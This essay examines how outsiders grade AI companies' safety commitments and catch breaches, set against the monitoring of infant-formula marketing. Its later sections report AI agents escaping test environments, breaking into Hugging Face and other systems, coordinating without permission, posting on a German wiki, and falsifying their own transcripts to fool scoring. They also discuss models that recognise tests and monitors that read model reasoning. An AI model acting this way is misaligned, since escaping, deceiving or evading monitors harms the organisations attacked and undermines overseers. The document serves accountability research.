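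The companies rank in a similar order in each column, but their scores differ widely between columns. OpenAI's 83% and 33% can both be right because the two assessments used different standards. Wang and colleagues often gave OpenAI a point just for showing that it did something, such as testing its models internally, while SaferAI would have given it full marks only if it had committed in writing to the practices of a mature, dangerous industry. A newspaper could truthfully report either that OpenAI meets most of its safety commitments or that it gets a third of the marks for safety planning.

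The similar order is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the AI scorecards draw largely on the same company publications, and a company that publishes a lot has an advantage on all of them. The Future of Life Institute also used evidence that SaferAI had collected and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, though its own panel decided the grades. By contrast, the 1996 survey of mothers used separate evidence to find the same formula marketing practices that IBFAN had reported.

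Meta's and Google DeepMind's scores vary widely depending on what a group measures. SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework commits it to do more to predict how a model might cause harm and to monitor models after release. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on written commitments, since the other ratings also count things like published safety research.

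The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for safety frameworks in July 2026 because neither has one. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, while DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. If frameworks make AI safer, both companies deserve the bad grade, but only Mistral broke a promise. The summer edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also noted that companies in China rely less on voluntary promises because the government already regulates AI there. A watchdog that wants to hold companies to their promises should record the two cases differently.

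### What companies say about their grades

Google DeepMind told TIME in July 2025 that the ratings from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute didn't take all of its safety work into account. This is true of SaferAI's ratings, which cover only the company's framework. The objection is weaker against the institute's ratings, because its panel also looked at research and policies, and the institute let companies supply unpublished information.

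Mistral responded to its F by saying that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that because it publishes its weights, its customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection has some merit, because one indicator covers protections that stop customers from training away a model's safeguards, and such protections are very hard to maintain once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework while keeping its weights open.

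Axios also pointed out that several of the institute's experts are prominent researchers and advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. Their views probably had more influence on the grades for existential safety than on, say, the finding that only two of the nine companies had published a whistleblowing policy.

Some companies grade themselves. Meta says it kept its White House commitment to share information with other companies and governments, citing the material it publishes about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting, and gave Meta credit for information sharing only because of other things it shares. They were more positive about a page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about it. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its promises, but outsiders can use it as a starting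 point for checking.

### Have the grades changed what companies do?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, while at first there was little or no interest. But participation seems to have stalled. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies covered took part in the December edition, and in July 2026 five of nine did. A company can also answer the survey without making its models safer.

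Whistleblowing policies show a more concrete change. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its policy in full, and a year later Anthropic had too. The index may have encouraged Anthropic, but there is no direct evidence that it did. OpenAI published its policy after the press revealed that it was using highly restrictive agreements to stop people from criticising it, so journalists deserve much of the credit for that.

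TIME reported that SaferAI's score for xAI rose from 0% to 18% between October 2024 and July 2025, and its score for Meta rose from 14% to 22%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, says in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans". However, xAI and Meta had already promised governments written plans by the Seoul deadline, which fell between the two ratings. SaferAI had also changed its method, and its scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell over the same period.

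The evidence is clearer that grades have failed to stop companies from weakening their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the best grades in July 2026, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. They knew at the time that outside groups were grading them.

Scorecards may do more good indirectly, through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that rates technology and telecoms companies on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen used internal documents and interviews, including with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information.

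An AI campaigner could use a scorecard in the same way, though the overall grade would be the least useful part. A C+ doesn't show which promise Anthropic broke, or whether it broke any. Wang and colleagues published 480 separate scores with reasons and sources, and these are a much better starting point for an accusation that a company would have to answer.

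## What happened when a watchdog accused an AI company of a specific breach?

An accusation that names a promise, a product and a date is harder for a company to dismiss than a grade of C+. Several recent accusations of this kind came from the Midas Project, the group that graded the Seoul signatories. Founded by Tyler Johnston, the group first campaigned to get Cognition, a coding-agent startup that had told the public virtually nothing about safety, to publish a safety policy.

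In its later work, the group checks companies that already have a safety policy. It records changes to the large AI companies' policies, and what it regards as violations of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", including the safety tests it had run. In Seoul it promised to be publicly transparent about how it assesses risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without publishing a report.

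Anyone could see that the report was missing, and journalists were asking about it by early April. Google replied that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer report later that month.

At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was fulfilling them. The report had already been out for four months by then, but the letter also asked Google to set a timetable for future reports.

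Neither promise set a deadline, so Google could argue that a report after 22 days still counted. Its defence that the model was "experimental" is weaker, because the White House promise covered public releases and the public could use this model. If the report is supposed to help people judge a model before they rely on it, three weeks is a long delay.

### xAI's limit on lying

The first version of xAI's framework, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version that August included a numerical limit, which is rare in these documents. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to answer differently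 and counts how often it contradicts itself.

A limit of 50% is generous. One week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch spotted the mismatch. The Information reported it about a month after the release, in the week California's governor signed SB 53, and cited the company's own documents. "xAI is violating the safety policy, and trying to do so quietly," Stein-Perlman said.

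According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. This argument has some merit, since a programmer who wants a function fixed may not care how the model answers loaded questions. But a coding agent also reports on its own work, and it can do real damage if it lies about whether it ran the tests. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is greater when it acts on a computer than when it only talks. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the policy, which it had finished only a week earlier.

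xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", evidently a slip for dishonesty.) That is under the limit, but only just. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied half the time would usually score somewhere between 47% and 53%, so 49% is weak evidence that the model was on the right side of the line. xAI may have paid more attention to its limit after the accusation, or this model may simply have scored better.

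### The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework

The two sides in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed about one row of a table.

OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. It couldn't rule that out either, so it treated a model as High in this area for the first time. That decision brought in the following row from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

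| Column | OpenAI's entry for High cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
| Associated risk | More attacks, on a larger scale. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls could undermine its ability to track and reduce all other risks |
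| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse "for external deployment"; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; work on cyberdefence |

A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

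OpenAI did not claim to have the misalignment safeguards in place. It was monitoring its own staff's use of its coding models only asynchronously, so a monitor might notice a harmful action after the model had taken it. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework calls for. Instead, it said in an added note that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and was meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

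The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation on 10 February, five days after OpenAI published the system card.

On the Midas Project's reading, the High rating is enough to require safeguards. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, though it includes other conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI's drafters evidently added conditions there when they wanted them. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. That suggests OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in the safeguards report, but it used that case as a reason not to need a report.

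OpenAI's reading relies on the risk column. The framework ties each safeguard to a risk. Only one risk in this row comes from the model itself rather than from a hacker using it, and that risk depends on long-range autonomy. If a model can't act alone for long, the safeguard has little to protect against.

A second table in the framework also gives OpenAI's position some support. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High or Critical in any category. This rule would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High cybersecurity rating always triggered the safeguards. But it would still matter for biology and AI self-improvement, whose High rows don't mention misalignment, so the two rules are compatible on the Midas Project's reading.

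The best evidence for OpenAI comes from one of its critics. When the framework came out in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that a High cyber rating would "probably" require misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". So OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity when it defended itself ten months later. Other readers thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told his followers that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

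The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the requirement is in the requirements column and the words OpenAI relies on are in the column that explains the danger. But a careful reader could have been unsure, so this is a probable breach rather than a clear one like xAI's.

OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to test for that. It used proxies and its own experts' judgement instead. The results in the system card are mixed. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of longer, multi-stage attacks.

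OpenAI couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed the model had it. It couldn't confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, but because it had no clear evidence of autonomy, it proceeded as if the model lacked it. Assuming High cyber capability required misuse safeguards that OpenAI had already spent months building, while assuming autonomy would have required safeguards it didn't have.

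In the ACASH case in India, the government was to blame for the confusion over the rules, whereas OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract, and a California court might not apply that principle here, but the reasoning still applies because a company would otherwise benefit from drafting its promises badly. The Midas Project argued more simply that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before it released the model.

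OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had taken up the complaint.

### Google's Deep Think update

A week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult problems. Google's safety framework provides for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

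That comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because Deep Think spends more computing time on each problem than the ordinary model. Google had reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think, and a rise from 45% to 85% still looks like a material increase in performance.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, so the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

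The inference is plausible but unproven, since it rests largely on timing and on one test score. Even if it is right, Google may have kept its promise to run evaluations, since it told the Midas Project that it had run them. Nobody outside the company could check this claim during the seven days. The case does establish that Google's first answer was incomplete, which the Midas Project learned only because it asked twice.

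### Had an unreleased OpenAI model crossed the "Critical" line?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including one it had not released, had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

The Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called Critical. If a model reaches it, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model can qualify for the cybersecurity level in two ways:

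- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone has given it only a general goal.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked several specialists whether the unreleased model met that definition. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" it did. Johnston agreed that it did on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording left room for dispute because the flaws the models exploited might not have included the most severe kind.

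His caveat applies only to the first route. The second is easier to argue because it doesn't require flaws of every severity, though OpenAI could still reply that the attack was not "novel" or that the target was not "hardened". The framework defines neither term precisely. A watchdog would also need detailed records of what the models did, which OpenAI had.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once it had finished its review.

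Johnston also asked, "Where are the safeguards now?" In February, OpenAI had defended itself by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, so even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company now seemed to need the misalignment safeguards.

In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, and it paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security controls in place (Fortune, 2026). The company complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Later that month, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI's largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold while smaller work continued.

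OpenAI also introduced monitoring for all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response that can interrupt a dangerous action. This does much to fix the weakness OpenAI admitted in February, that its monitoring could not prevent harm.

So OpenAI eventually changed its conduct, at some expense. The watchdogs may have contributed, but the break-in by its own models was enough reason to act. It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully kept its promise, because pausing "some" work may not count as a halt. An outsider would need to know how much work on Astra continued and when OpenAI decided what its Critical safeguards should be. The announcement about Astra also doesn't show whether the model in the July incident had reached the Critical threshold.

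### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Eleven days later, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. This accusation concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May and designated as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

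In this framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates such risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", with Tier 3 the most dangerous. It also said it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September contained no tiers.

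OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

The amount of missing information varies by risk. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's description of Tier 3 is almost word for word its description of Critical, the rating it had published for Astra, so a reader with both documents could quickly work out the tier. The top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the older framework in the same way. For manipulation, OpenAI hasn't defined separate tiers, so it had no tier to publish.

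The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control. Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. After the events of July, customers and regulators might reasonably have wanted to know whether Astra had reached that tier. OpenAI published relevant tests in Astra's system card and reported, for example, that Astra was less likely to take destructive actions than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But that comparison doesn't show which tier Astra belongs in.

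The case that OpenAI broke its word is weaker here than in the February accusation. OpenAI never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. It made an exception for cases where tiers are not practicable, and it called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Details might also have appeared in "other reporting". The breach would be much more serious if OpenAI didn't assess loss of control under the new framework at all, but missing tiers can't prove that it skipped the assessment.

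### Evidence, speed and corrections

| Case | What gave it away | Time until the accusation | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No report at release | Questions within two weeks, parliamentarians' letter after five months | Published a card after 22 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | A score in xAI's own documents | About a month | Released a later model just under the limit |
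| GPT-5.3-Codex | A note in the system card | Five days | Promised clearer wording |
| Deep Think update | A test score and the timing of the next release | Not clear | Released the next model with its own card |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI's disclosure of the incident | Within days of the disclosure | Rated Astra Critical and paused some work |
| Missing risk tiers | Nothing in three system cards | Eleven days after the latest release | Denied a breach |

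Outsiders could establish a breach most firmly when it involved a number or a missing document. Anyone could see, without inside knowledge, that 71.9 is more than 50 or that Google hadn't published a report. When the promise depended on a phrase such as "material increase" or "novel", the company could always offer another interpretation, and Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

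Accusations against AI companies can also come much faster than IBFAN's global reports. The 2017 edition included violations from as far back as June 2014, while the Midas Project challenged GPT-5.3-Codex in less than a week. But the public could already use each model by the time anyone objected. A formula company that takes down an illegal billboard after five days loses the rest of the campaign. OpenAI would have faced a comparable loss only if it had withdrawn the model.

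None of the three companies conceded a breach in its replies. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest correction, though Google had said a card was coming anyway. The most substantial change was OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra, which came six months after the Midas Project's complaint and only weeks after the break-in.

These accusations also depended heavily on what the companies disclosed. OpenAI drew attention to its missing safeguards by writing a note about them, and xAI's documents contained the score used as evidence against it. A company that published less would have been harder to accuse, at least until someone noticed that its report was missing.

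## What can outsiders check, and what stays hidden inside the company?

A formula advert only works if mothers see it, and anyone who sees it can report it. But many AI safety promises concern tests, security and decisions that the public never sees, so a company can break one without anyone outside noticing.

### Three ways to check a promise

The main AI promises fall into three groups, depending on what an outsider needs in order to check them:

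| What an outsider needs | Promises | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Publish a safety framework; publish a report with each major model; announce a roadmap for safety controls by 31 December 2026 | Looking for Mistral's framework and not finding one |
| A released model to test | Mark AI-generated images and sound; stop users from getting help with weapons; keep a model's rate of lying under a stated limit | Rerunning the honesty test on one of xAI's Grok models |
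| Access inside the company | Protect unreleased weights from theft; test for dangerous capabilities before release; monitor the models that staff use; halt development at a threshold | Reading the records of a company's internal tests |

Documents are the easiest thing for outsiders to check, but outsiders can usually confirm only that the company published them, not that their contents are true. If a company reports in a system card that a model failed to plan a cyberattack, readers have to take the company's word for it.

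Outsiders can get independent evidence by testing a released model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that METR evaluated in early 2025 without DeepSeek's involvement. Such testing works well for checking safeguards, because an outsider who gets a chatbot to help with a weapon has shown that the safeguard failed.

Outside testing works less well for finding out what a model could do without its safeguards. Companies run many of their own tests with the safeguards turned off, while the public gets a version that refuses dangerous requests. If that version won't plan a cyberattack, a tester can't easily tell whether it can't or is refusing. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused during tests of its abilities. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026),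 OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, which risks overestimating the model but not underestimating it.

A large share of the promises can be checked only with inside access. Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators for the White House commitments. By a rough sorting, outsiders could check about 15 from public documents and three, all on marking or detecting AI-generated content, by testing released products. Ten need inside access, and two, on privacy and protecting children, need a mix of these methods. Other people might sort a few differently, but the ten include everything on red-teaming and the security of weights, where a broken promise could do the most damage.

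### Why more visits don't always help

Suppose that 5% of the shops in a city break the Code, and a volunteer visits 60 shops chosen at random. The chance that the volunteer finds nothing wrong is 95% at each shop and 0.95^60, or just under 5%, across all 60. The volunteer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If only 1% of shops break the Code, that chance falls to 45%, and the volunteer needs 299 visits to bring it back to 95%.

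This assumes that the volunteer notices every breach. If a share *p* of shops break the Code and the volunteer notices a breach with probability *d*, the probability of finding at least one breach in *n* visits is 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. A volunteer who misses half of the breaches needs about 120 visits instead of 60, which is tedious but possible.

Suppose a manager at an AI company lets staff use a new model before the safeguards in the company's framework are ready, and nobody writes the decision down. People who chat with the company's public model have no chance of noticing, so *d* is zero. The formula then gives 1 − 1^*n*, which is zero for any number of conversations *n*.

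Access to internal records raises *d* above zero, but the breach may still be extremely rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a Claude model had broken into, or helped to break into, a real organisation's systems. An inspector who read 60 of those runs at random would have had about one chance in 400 of picking at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have needed to read about 55,000 runs. Reading that many requires software, and someone still has to specify what the software should look for.

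### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April 2026. The records were in its files for about three months before the company began searching for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic found all three of its incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. It told the public on 30 July.

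Anthropic's evaluation partner had mistakenly left some test machines connected to the internet, and both companies believed the machines were cut off. For three months, no outsider could have tipped off a watchdog, and Anthropic couldn't have answered accurately if a watchdog had asked. An honest company can publish a false statement about its safeguards because nobody has checked them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' behavior was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

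OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI believes its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Outsiders uncovered one incident themselves. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. Nolan (2026) found that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own only after Reuters reported the story, although some of its staff had known for weeks. Other researchers then traced the agents to more places, including a chemistry wiki built by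 a high school teacher and a university's public web statistics (Fortune, 2026).

These researchers could do the work because the agents had left the company's network and written on public websites. If the agents had acted only on OpenAI's computers, outsiders would have had no edit history to read.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of possible incidents. Like IBFAN's figure for formula violations, this is a count, not a rate. It includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone.

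### Unreleased models and models that recognise a test

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Promises tied to public releases, such as the White House commitment to publish a report with each significant new model, don't apply to models like that. Outsiders can't test them and may not know they exist.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models. METR looked at whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. A few months later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating without permission on its own systems,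 which supports METR's warning.

Even an evaluator with full access can get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended. A language model may also behave better during a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

In the Anthropic incidents, the models made the opposite mistake. The prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that everything around it was staged and went ahead. An older model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it had recognised that a system was real, while Anthropic's newest model stopped. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, but Mythos 5's reasoning suggests that a model's behaviour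 can depend on whether it treats the consequences as real, which makes good behaviour in an obvious test less reassuring.

The records of a test may also be inaccurate, because AI agents can falsify their own transcripts. Volunteers who photograph a tin of formula don't have this problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scoring system would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

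### Whistleblowers

Some formula marketing was also hidden. A sales representative who pays a doctor to recommend a brand does so in private, and both have reason to keep it secret. A few of these arrangements became public because someone involved talked. Syed Aamir Raza, a Nestlé salesman in Pakistan, resigned in 1997 and gave campaigners company records that he said showed gifts to doctors, though Nestlé disputed his account. When researchers asked, some health workers in the four-country survey of 1996 also admitted accepting gifts.

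A formula company's payment to a doctor always involves someone outside the company, but when an AI company decides to skip a safety test, the only witnesses are likely to be employees, who have a lot to lose by speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

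California's SB 53 now gives some employees legal protection. It covers warnings about "catastrophic" risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which Sayidali and colleagues consider too high a threshold. An employee who feared that a model would break into one company's servers might not qualify. But the law also protects employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, for instance by ignoring its own published framework, which is the kind of breach a watchdog would most want to hear about. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, so fewer employees qualify than campaigners had hoped.

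It also matters whom the employee tells. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, said existing law generally protects Californians who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to the press or a private group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, some of which they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation.

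All three researchers deny acting outside their jobs. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article by advocates for whistleblowers. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and what the researchers shared is unclear, so outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair. Some of the information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which the company has good reason to protect.

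The firings will probably discourage other employees from talking to groups like the Midas Project, whatever the facts turn out to be. An employee who has proof that a company broke its safety framework is much safer taking it to California's attorney general. A responsible watchdog should tell its sources this, even though it might then never see the proof.

A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

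Employees can also speak more freely once they resign. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. But a watchdog can't tell from a general warning like this which promise a company broke. The insiders who spoke about the German wiki were more useful in that respect. The site's edit history could show what the agents had written, but not that people at OpenAI already knew. The researchers supplied the edits for Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), and two people familiar with the matter helped tie them to OpenAI.

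### Incident reports

The companies' own accounts of the July incidents are detailed and often unflattering. OpenAI admitted that it had missed early warnings, and Anthropic admitted that one of its models kept attacking systems it had identified as real. A watchdog could hardly have discovered either fact without these disclosures.

But the company decides when to publish such an account and what to put in it. OpenAI told the public about its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it, yet said nothing about the wiki until reporters did. It then promised to publish rules for when it will disclose misbehaviour by its models. Those rules could be useful to watchdogs if they include deadlines, because a late report is easy to prove once the date of the incident is public.

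SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the reports are confidential. California will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving government the power to check their claims. It argues that California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and in June 2026 Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

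### Outside evaluators

METR's study of the Hugging Face break-in is probably the closest look outsiders have had at a failure inside a frontier AI company. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

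However, OpenAI set the terms. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of those terms. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice when METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, so it does not seem to have been trying to keep information from METR.

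But OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, and the earlier incidents during training were out of scope. METR could therefore report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had responded properly to the warning signs in May, which outsiders also need to know to judge whether the company kept its safety promises. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) raised reports that the company had restricted the independent audit.

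The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report couldn't veto it, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could withhold information about themselves or leave the project without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined and then dropped out after a bad result, readers wouldn't know. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It takes no payment for these assessments, but it can only do them if the companies invite it.

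A company can also choose not to let outsiders in. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic could have made either decision in good faith, but both were up to the company.

Evaluators are more independent when they run the tests on their own machines, because they also hold the records. According to OpenAI, the UK institute noticed unusual data transfers during its tests of OpenAI models on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the institute reported an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in another of its tests a week later. The institute did not need either company to discover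 these incidents in order to know about them.

### Courts and investigators

Some hidden payments to promote formula came out only because a government agency could demand answers. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that, from 2008 to 2013, Mead Johnson's Chinese subsidiary had paid health workers at state hospitals to recommend its formula. Mead Johnson paid $12 million to settle the case. A volunteer in a hospital waiting room would have had little chance of spotting the payments to health workers.

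Lawsuits can also make internal documents public. Many of the OpenAI founders' early emails came out through Elon Musk's case against the company. They show a lot about who wanted to control OpenAI but much less about how it tests its models, because people who sue ask for documents that help their own case. A judge may also seal sensitive material, and if the parties settle early, most of the documents may never come out.

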